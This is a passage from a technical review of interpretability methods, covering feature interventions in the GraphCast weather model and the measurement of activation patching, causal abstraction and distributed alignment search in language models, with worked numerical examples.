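All of these experiments change an emulator's inputs or the state it passes from one step to the next. Researchers have also changed activations inside the network, using the same tools as for language models. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers. One of the 4,096 features in the autoencoder they studied most closely is active around tropical cyclones, and strengthening it produced stronger storms. Other features are tied to particular points of the mesh, the network of points on the globe where GraphCast does its internal calculations, whatever the weather there. MacMillan and Ouellette regarded these features as spurious and possibly undesirable.

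In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tested whether GraphCast uses features locked to its mesh. They counted a feature as mesh-locked if it stayed at the same mesh points when they rotated the weather around the globe by five different angles, and six features met this standard. Removing one of them increased the two-day forecast error in a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature with similar coverage that was tied to land had almost no effect. GraphCast thus relies on a quantity with no obvious meteorological meaning, although many of the mesh-locked features mattered much less.

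Gu and Last then turned to features that they had linked to physical processes. GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly tropical cyclones intensify, so they chose one feature associated with convection and one with rotation of the air near the surface, and changed both in forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying storms. At every six-hour step, within 1,500 km of the storm's initial position, they replaced the feature's activation $f$ by

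$$f' = f + (\alpha - 1)\,\max(f - f_{\text{normal}},\, 0),$$

where $f_{\text{normal}}$ is its usual value at that place and time of year without a storm. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the excess caused by the storm, and values above 1 amplify it.

With $\alpha = 0$, the central pressure of the forecast storms fell by a median of 2.5 hectopascals less than before for the convection feature and 3.0 less for the rotation feature. For control features that are active equally often around the globe, the median difference was below 0.1. This control is weaker than it looks, because inside the storms these features are only about 2% as active as the group of convection features. The formula changes a feature in proportion to its excess activation, so it barely changed the control features. Random directions of the same size as the real intervention would be a better comparison, but Gu and Last ran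 these only for a group of three convection features, not for the single features above.

With the best value of $\alpha$ for each storm, amplifying the features brought the forecasts closer to ERA5, reducing the error in central pressure by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for rotation. A forecaster would not know the best value in advance, so Gu and Last also chose $\alpha$ for each storm using only the other six (leave-one-out). The gain from the convection feature then disappeared, with a median error of 7.43 hectopascals compared with 6.40 for the unmodified forecast. For Typhoon Haishen, the error rose from 4.87 to 12.88 because the amplified storm became far too deep. Amplifying the rotation feature still helped, with a median error of 2.54, but adding the average error of the other six forecasts to the predicted pressure did slightly better, at 2.28.

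The success of the rotation feature shows that it gives reliable control over the forecast, but not that GraphCast uses it to represent rotation. ERA5 provides the pressure that the storm should have reached, but not how much the pressure should change when someone triples a particular activation. The original forecasts made the storms too weak, so any intervention that deepens them by about the right amount would reduce the error, whatever its mechanism. ERA5 is also an imperfect target, since its lowest pressures are more than 40 hectopascals higher than the best measurements of these storms.

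### What agreement with a reference response establishes

Agreement with a good reference response shows that an emulator's output depends on its input in the right way. For example, an emulator of the system with the hidden driver could now include $z$ among its inputs. If its $y$ does not respond to a push on $x$ but follows $t e^{-t}$ after a push on $z$, the emulator is not using $x$ as a stand-in for $z$, even though the two are correlated in the training data. Forecast accuracy would be less direct evidence of this. The conclusion covers only the variables and forcings that the researcher tested, and only pushes small enough for the response to stay linear.

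The same agreement does not show how the network computes its output. The correct forecast of $y$ after a time $\tau$ is $e^{-\tau}(y + \tau z)$. One network could carry $y$ and $z$ through its layers as separate numbers and add them at the end. Another could add them in its first layer and carry only the sum. Both give the same output for every input, so they respond identically to every push, large or small, and no reference response can be used to distinguish them. Yet only the first network has a number in its middle layers that represents $z$.

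As with grammar and BERT's activations, physics can predict the effect of changing a number inside the network only once somebody has established what the number represents and in what units. One could amplify GraphCast's convection feature and compare the resulting storm with one from a physics-based model with strengthened convection, but only by assuming that the feature represents convection and that a given increase in it corresponds to a known amount of heating. Gu and Last base their labels on statistical association alone, so the feature may be a learned causal variable or may only vary along with one.

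Language models have no equivalent of EAMv3 that could supply even the right response to a changed input. Some researchers apply linear response theory to language models, under the name "susceptibilities", but they measure the responses in the model itself.

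## Logit difference and the share of it that a patch restores

Researchers mostly measure a patch's effect on a language model by the change in the logit difference. No theory predicts how large this change should be, so they divide it by the total effect, which is the change from switching the whole prompt. This gives the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch reproduces.

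For a correct token $r$ and a chosen wrong token $r'$, with logits $\ell$ and probabilities $p$, the logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell_r - \ell_{r'} = \ln \frac{p_r}{p_{r'}}.$$

Researchers usually call the prompt whose right answer is $r$ the clean prompt, and the altered one the corrupted prompt. They copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and compute the recovery score:

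$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

All three logit differences compare the same two tokens. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the whole prompt back.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery score is then (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. In terms of odds, the correct token is 20 times as likely as the wrong one in the clean run, 0.37 times as likely in the corrupted run and 7.4 times as likely after the patch.

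### Scores above 1 and below 0

The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the logit differences above are the sum of contributions from two heads. In the clean run, head A contributes +4 and head B contributes −1, which gives 3. In the corrupted run, A contributes −1 and B contributes 0, which gives −1. Restoring only A gives 4 + 0 = 4, a score of 1.25. Restoring only B gives −1 − 1 = −2, a score of −0.25. Restoring both gives 3, a score of 1. A score above 1 can arise when a patch restores contributions that raise the logit difference but not those that normally lower it. For the same reason, patching one direction within an activation can score higher than patching the whole activation.

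Real models contain heads like B. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI in GPT-2 small, name mover heads copy the unrepeated name to the output. S-inhibition heads make the name movers pay less attention to the repeated name. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the S-inhibition heads on corrupted IOI prompts and got a score of 1.04 (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*).

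Much larger scores often come from a small denominator. If the logit difference is 0.2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises it to 1 scores 5. Suppose a second pair of prompts has logit differences of 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Its score is 0.5, and the average of the two scores is 2.75. Averaging the logit differences across pairs before computing the score gives 0.71. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with a small denominator, leaving 229 of 256 in one task. The average then covers only prompts where the corruption clearly changes the model's preference.

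### Probability, KL divergence and accuracy

Other metrics give the same patch a different score. For simplicity, suppose the two tokens share all of the probability, so the correct one has probability $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$. The last column of the table applies the recovery formula to each metric.

| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.75 |
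| Probability of the correct token | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.895 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.075 | 0.031 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probability score is higher because probability levels off near 1. Raising the logit difference from −1 to 3 in four equal steps restores a quarter of it each time, but the same steps restore 34%, 34%, 22% and 10% of the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a head can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do. But adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

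Measuring probability can also miss harmful heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. On their corrupted IOI prompts, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. One of the negative name movers lowered the probability by 0.022, so the test missed it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005 and the test missed both negative name movers. The logit difference can still detect them because it has no lower limit.

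The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the output over the whole vocabulary with that of the clean run:

$$D = \sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}.$$

KL divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the share restored by this measure can never exceed 1. A patch that overshoots to a logit difference of 4 has a recovery score of 1.25, but a share of 0.98 by KL divergence. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction, but also tracks changes unrelated to the task.

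Accuracy measures only whether the right token ranks first. In the example, a patch that raised the logit difference from −1 to −0.1 would leave accuracy unchanged, while a smaller increase, from −0.1 to 0.1, would change the answer from wrong to right. Most behaviours depend on many components with moderate effects, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend accuracy for confirming a finished hypothesis rather than for finding those components.

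The logit difference can increase because the correct logit rose or because the wrong one fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each separately. It also ignores every other token, so it can be high even when the model would output neither of the two. *Beyond Patching* (2026) therefore also reports the difference between the two probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1. For tasks with many right answers, such as completing a year later than a given one, this metric can add up the probabilities of all admissible tokens. In the two-token example it gives 0.895 again, since it is a linear function of the probability. For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options.

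Different metrics can give similar results. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares KL divergence with a measure of similarity between internal vectors on one task in Llama-3.1-8B. The two metrics highlight nearly the same heads and neurons, although the only evidence for this is a visual comparison of two heat maps.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

An early experiment by Zhang and Nanda shows how much the choice can matter. Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models recall facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, mainly in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the subject, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They tested GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on 145 pairs of prompts, 49% of which it answered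 correctly. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

The effect at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replaced subjects. Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison with different numbers of layers and found that the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

The table also compares token positions by giving the ratio of the summed effect at the last subject token to the summed effect at the middle subject tokens.

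| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token appears either more than four times as important as the middle tokens or less important, depending on the combination. Nobody knows independently how much each token should matter, so we cannot tell from the experiment which ratio is right.

Zhang and Nanda give reasons to distrust the noise. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise on the repeated name, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 when Zhang and Nanda swapped the name instead. They suspect that noise puts the network in states it does not normally reach, and they recommend replacing tokens and measuring the logit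 difference. However, noise does not always exaggerate, since replacing tokens gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a larger model.

### Restoring and disrupting an activation

The recovery score measures the result of a restoring experiment, in which the researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. In a disrupting experiment, the researcher copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring as a test of whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and disrupting as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

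Whether a site is necessary or sufficient depends on the state of the rest of the network, as their made-up circuit shows. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Disrupting either the head or the neuron prevents the right answer. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is enough, because its clean output already contains the result of the earlier steps. A sufficient site may therefore only pass on what other components have computed.

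In practice, restoring or removing an activation often has only a partial effect. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in an answer. When they replaced the answer's tokens with average vectors, the model reported the lowest level of confidence. They then restored the original activation at one position and one layer. Restoring the line break right after the answer recovered part of the original confidence, most of all at layer 25. Restoring the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30, where the activation feeds almost directly into the output. Replacing either activation with an average in the clean run only partly disrupted the reports. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over several layers or that other pathways compensate.

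Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two experiments differ. Write $Y(s, m)$ for the logit difference when a component has its output from run $m$ and everything that bypasses it comes from run $s$, where $c$ stands for clean and $k$ for corrupted. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{restoring effect} &= Y(k,c) - Y(k,k),\\
\text{disrupting effect} &= Y(c,c) - Y(c,k),\\
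\text{interaction} &= Y(c,c) - Y(k,c) - Y(c,k) + Y(k,k).
\end{aligned}$$

The disrupting effect equals the restoring effect plus the interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI prompts and corrupted versions with three unrelated names. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9, had a restoring effect of 2.575 and a disrupting effect of 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. It ranked first by restoring effect and twelfth by disrupting effect. Disrupting the heads that help detect the repeated name did clear harm, but restoring them had almost no effect, because their output is useful only if other heads are also in their clean state.

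The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it is at most the product of how far the component's output moves between the two runs, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and how strongly the later computation curves between those states. If the later computation is linear there, the interaction is zero. Similar prompts should therefore give similar results in both directions. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 for agreement prompts that differ in one word. For IOI, the correlation was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

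### Compensation by later components

Disrupting a component can also have a small effect because later components make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect by converting its output directly into logits, which leaves out any influence through later layers. They then replaced the layer's output with its value on another prompt and measured the effect after the later layers had run on the changed input. For most prompts and layers, this second effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the later layers also lose part of their input.

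McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two causes. After they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the correct token. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backup heads.

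Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. This amount varied widely between tokens, and sometimes removing the head raised the logit.

Part of this compensation, possibly 30%, involves no other head or MLP layer. Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the final vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the others usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a removed direct effect $d$, Rushing and Nanda derive

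$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\, d.$$

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in length therefore offsets more than half of the head's effect. The same formula applies to a logit difference, which is usually much smaller than 15, so the distortion is smaller too.

Because of compensation, a small disrupting effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, though some of the effect usually remains visible. A head's effect also depends on which other heads are working. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the name movers, the disrupting effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another's changed from −0.36 to +0.24, which means that the head normally harms the answer but began to help it. Three other backup heads had about the same effect in both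 conditions.

### Whether an effect survives a change elsewhere

If patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5, using this number to explain a larger mechanism assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head behaved differently. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally cannot test this assumption.

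Consider two sites, A and B, where the output of A influences B. Let the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their outputs, both 0 in the clean run, and let B compute $b = a/2$. If a researcher patches A and lets B recompute, the network moves along the line $b = a/2$. If the researcher patches B alone, $a$ stays at 0. All single-site experiments therefore fall on these two lines. Now compare two hypotheses about the logit difference:

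$$y_1 = 3 + a + 0.5\,b, \qquad y_2 = 3 + a + 0.5\,b - 0.5\,a\left(b - \tfrac{a}{2}\right).$$

The extra term in $y_2$ is zero on both lines, because $a = 0$ on one and $b = a/2$ on the other.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
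| Patch both | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.25 |

No single-site experiment can distinguish the hypotheses. When A is clean, patching B adds 0.5 under both. Once A has changed, patching B still adds 0.5 under the first hypothesis (4.5 − 4) but adds nothing under the second (4.25 − 4.25).

Kadu and colleagues calculate how many such ambiguities exist. Suppose the logit difference is a polynomial of degree 3 or less in the outputs of $k$ sites, and all connections between the sites are linear, as here. For two sites, the polynomial has 10 coefficients. Patching one site moves the outputs along a line, on which the polynomial becomes a cubic in one variable with 4 coefficients. The two lines share the clean state, so single-site patches give at most 7 independent constraints. The remaining 3 of 10 dimensions, or 30.0%, stay undetermined however many single-site patches are made. For five sites there are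 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. Patching the sites together, using four values per site in every combination, can determine all the coefficients.

These are percentages of hypotheses, so they do not measure how often real models contain hidden interactions. They also depend on how A affects B. Only terms of degree 5 or more can stay hidden if the effect passes through a normalisation step, and no polynomial term can stay completely hidden if it passes through a simple softmax or gate.

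To see how much of the problem remains in trained models, Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each run they patched the outputs of two attention layers, separately and together, and measured how much each output favoured one answer token over the other. The states no longer lay exactly on two lines, so single-site patching could in principle detect every cubic term, but the term that the theory singles out was hard to detect this way. In 171 of the 185 runs, its mean square was more than ten times as large when both sites changed as when only one did. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher than the ratio for 95% of randomly chosen cubic terms. Single-site data would therefore provide only weak evidence about such an interaction if it existed. The analysis does not show that the interaction exists, and Kadu and colleagues designed the analysis after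 inspecting the data.

They tested for an interaction directly by running the two interventions that single-site patching leaves out. Let $u$ and $v$ be replacement outputs for the earlier and the later head, and let 0 stand for the clean output. The four-point contrast is

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

It equals the change in the later head's effect when the earlier head changes from its clean output to $u$. In the example above, it is 0 for the first hypothesis and −0.5 for the second.

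Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with four S-inhibition heads as the earlier heads and three name movers as the later ones. Three prompts gave 31 usable runs, each with 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, the root mean square of $T$ was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. For an effect of 0.5, this would be an error of about 0.013. The largest deviation for a single combination was 17.4% in the median run.

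A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. In every template, the typical contrast was below 0.1 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. That range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so the 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. The template results, between 0.52% and 0.88% of the range, would correspond to roughly 3 to 6% of the typical effect. A planned comparison with heads with no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise. The replication therefore did not meet all of its registered criteria, and Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

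The test is also narrower than the original question. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output, so they measured whether the same output still has the same effect on the logits. S-inhibition heads normally change what the name movers attend to, and thus what they output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did let later heads recompute, and found a much larger dependence for the negative name movers. Disabling one S-inhibition head halved their effects, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. These are different heads, so the results do not conflict. But even though the effects of two fixed outputs nearly add up, a head's measured effect can still change when later heads recompute.

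Recovery scores are not fixed shares that researchers can add up across sites, because components also interact when they are patched in groups. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once had a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone.

### What a large effect rules out

A large change in the logit difference is good evidence against artifact (a), information that is present but unused. This evidence applies only to everything the patch changed as a whole. A small change does not show that the information is unused, because other components may have compensated or the effect may depend on a second site.

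The logit difference does not rule out artifact (b), a variable that co-varies with the real one. Dividing by the total effect does not help, because the total effect is measured on the same two prompts and has the same confound. If the prompts differ in both number and spelling, even a recovery score of 1 is consistent with either variable being responsible.

Artifact (c), an effect of the intervention itself, can also produce a substantial score. In the IOI example with exchanged roles, the logit difference is about 3.56 in the clean run and −3.56 in the corrupted run. A patch that destroys all information about the names, so that both get equal logits, would bring the difference to 0 and the recovery score to 0.5, as if it had restored half of the mechanism. Equal logits cannot produce a score near 1, but a default bias toward the clean run's answer could.

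Researchers can check for this kind of damage by making a comparable change that should not affect the answer. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* uses random vectors of the same length as the real patch. As a control, Kumaran and colleagues copied activations between questions on which the model had reported similar confidence. Any copying caused some disruption, but only copying between questions of high and low confidence moved the reports systematically towards the confidence of the source run. Such controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. They do not rule out that a patch carries the right information into a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary prompts, which would also move the logit difference in the expected direction.

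## Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patches after which the model gives the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. The recovery score instead compares the patched model with another run of the same model.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The network might first compute $S = a + b$ and then add $c$, in which case some site in the network should hold $S$. To test a site, a researcher can use (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the algorithm, replacing the base value of $S$ with the source value gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum of either input. In the network, the researcher copies the activation at the site from the source run into the base run and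 checks whether the output is also 12. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the algorithm agree on every pair, the site affects the network's output in the same way that $S$ affects the algorithm's.

Researchers call the algorithm, with its named variables, the high-level model. It is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on one of its variables and on the matching part of the network always has matching effects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state this exactly. An alignment map $\tau$ says which part of the network's state stands for which variable and translates the values of one into values of the other. The high-level model $H$ is a causal abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention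 $i$ on the aligned parts,

$$\tau\big(N_{i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network, runs it, and then translates the resulting state. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. The condition is strict because all variables must agree, not just the output, and every vector that $\tau$ translates as $S = 9$ must act like $S = 9$, even if no input produces that vector.

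IIA tests less than this. Let $Z$ be the site, $P$ a set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, and $Z(s)$ and $S(s)$ the values that the site and the variable take on the source. Then

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = H_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b) \,\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. Every copied activation comes from a real run. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, prove that tests of this kind amount to the full condition restricted to values that real inputs produce. Copying also means that nobody has to say which vectors stand for 9. As *PLOT* (2026) points out, a researcher who names a site has specified what to modify, but not how to translate its values.

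The formula also uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention, a limitation that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) stresses. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, measured what IIA misses as a result. They built six small systems, each with a known correct explanation and a flawed one. IIA told the explanations apart in only two of the six cases. In two of the other four, a metric could detect the flaw only by also disturbing the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues propose a metric that does this and also checks intermediate variables, and it detected all six flaws. But it needs the translation $\tau$ for every variable, which researchers rarely have for a language model.

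The rules of addition, not the model under test, determine that the answer should be 12, but they don't determine how much more probable it should be than the other answers. A patch that makes 12 only slightly more probable than the next answer therefore counts as much as one that makes it nearly certain.

### Choosing pairs that separate hypotheses

A high IIA is stronger evidence with some pairs of base and source inputs than with others. The table gives the predicted output for the base (1, 2, 3) when the researcher copies different quantities from three sources.

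| Copied quantity | Source (4, 5, 3) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| $c$ | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| $S = a + b$ | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Total $a + b + c$ | 12 | 15 | 20 |

The source (4, 5, 3) has the same $c$ as the base, so copying $S$ and copying the total both lead to 12. A network that holds the finished total at the site would therefore pass this test of $S$. With the source (4, 5, 6), copying $S$ and copying the total give different outputs, but copying $a$, $b$ or $c$ gives the same output because each is 3 higher than in the base. With (4, 7, 9), copying each of the five values gives a different output.

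The same problem affects the average. A site that holds the total gives the answer predicted for $S$ exactly when base and source have the same $c$. With random digits, this happens in 10% of pairs, so the site scores 10% and the researcher rejects it. If 90% of pairs have the same $c$, the same site scores 90%. Likewise, a site that carries only spelling would score 100% for number if every pair were like "key" and "keys".

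A researcher should therefore list the rival hypotheses first and then choose pairs for which the hypotheses predict different answers. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did this for prompts in which a technician uses the pronoun "they", a customer mentioned afterwards uses "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. A model that tracks who uses which pronoun answers "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun answers "she", and one that relies on a stereotype about technicians answers "he". Trinley and colleagues built three sets of pairs, and in each set two of these mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source prompt and the third predicts a different one.

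The choice of pairs had a large effect on IIA. On mixed data, tracking and repetition both reached 100% in Gemma-2-9B, but Trinley and colleagues warn that two mechanisms can score alike there simply because they often predict the same pronoun. When they trained on the set designed to isolate tracking, tracking reached only 52%, slightly less than the 55% that repetition and stereotype each reached. On the set designed to isolate repetition, the directions found for repetition scored 99%, compared with 26% for those found for tracking and 14% for those found for stereotype.

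Some rival hypotheses make the same prediction for every pair. Suppose the site stores the digits $a$ and $b$ separately, and a later layer adds them. Copying the whole site then has the same effect as copying $S$, whatever the source. To detect this, the researcher has to look for a smaller part of the site that carries $a$ alone. Copying that part from (4, 5, 6) would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

### Distributed alignment search

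A variable can be spread over many neurons, each of which also contributes to other variables. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions that carry a variable.

Their smallest example is a network that checks whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. It has two neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

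and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing $x_1$ by its source value should change the answer from false to true. Copying the neuron $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays false. But the two neurons are just the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the activation back gives two coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the researcher copies the first coordinate and then rotates the result forward again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

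In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS finds it by training:

1. Choose a high-level model, a variable in it, a site in the network, and the number $k$ of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source and save the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the site.
3. Rotate both activations, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base by those of the source, and rotate back. If the columns of the matrix $Q$ are the $k$ directions, the new activation is $\tilde h = h_b + QQ^\top (h_s - h_b)$.
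4. Let the remaining layers run and compute the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network now gives to the high-level model's answer.
5. Adjust the rotation to reduce the loss over many pairs, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
6. Fix the rotation and compute IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

If $k$ equals the full number of dimensions, $QQ^\top$ changes nothing and step 3 becomes whole-state patching. A small $k$ makes the claim more specific. Unlike IIA, the loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so DAS favours directions with a large effect even though the algorithm does not specify how large the effect should be.

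Testing on new pairs matters because DAS trains on the same predictions it is meant to test, often with many adjustable parameters. New pairs show whether the rotation has only memorised the old ones. They do not help if the same variables also change together in the new pairs, or if the patch works through a dormant pathway, a route that natural inputs do not activate. The restriction to rotations also matters, since a theorem shows that almost any algorithm can reach a perfect score if the alignment map can be any function.

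Geiger and colleagues obtained an IIA of 100% in two experiments, but the score means something different in each. In the first, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to answer yes if the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. DAS found directions for both equalities in the first layer, whereas sets of whole neurons reached at most 73%. In the second experiment, BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first of the differing words implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". The scores of 100% are for the training pairs, in the best of three runs.

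Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the directions they had found, to see whether part of them carried the identity of a single object or word. For the equality variable, such a part scored 50 to 51%, no better than chance. In BERT it scored 97 to 98%. The BERT site therefore held the two words separately, like a site that stores $a$ and $b$ instead of $S$. The network had not computed the relation between the words at that point, despite the perfect score.

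### Controls in the early DAS studies

A search with so much freedom might succeed even in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues tested this by applying DAS to untrained networks, which got the equality task right only half the time. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour from random structure unless the network is greatly oversized. Language models have thousands of dimensions per activation, which is a reason to run the same control on them.

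Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, did so with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on LLaMA. They asked it to answer "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts, which it did correctly 85% of the time. Their version of DAS also learns the number of dimensions. They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
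|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower and below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

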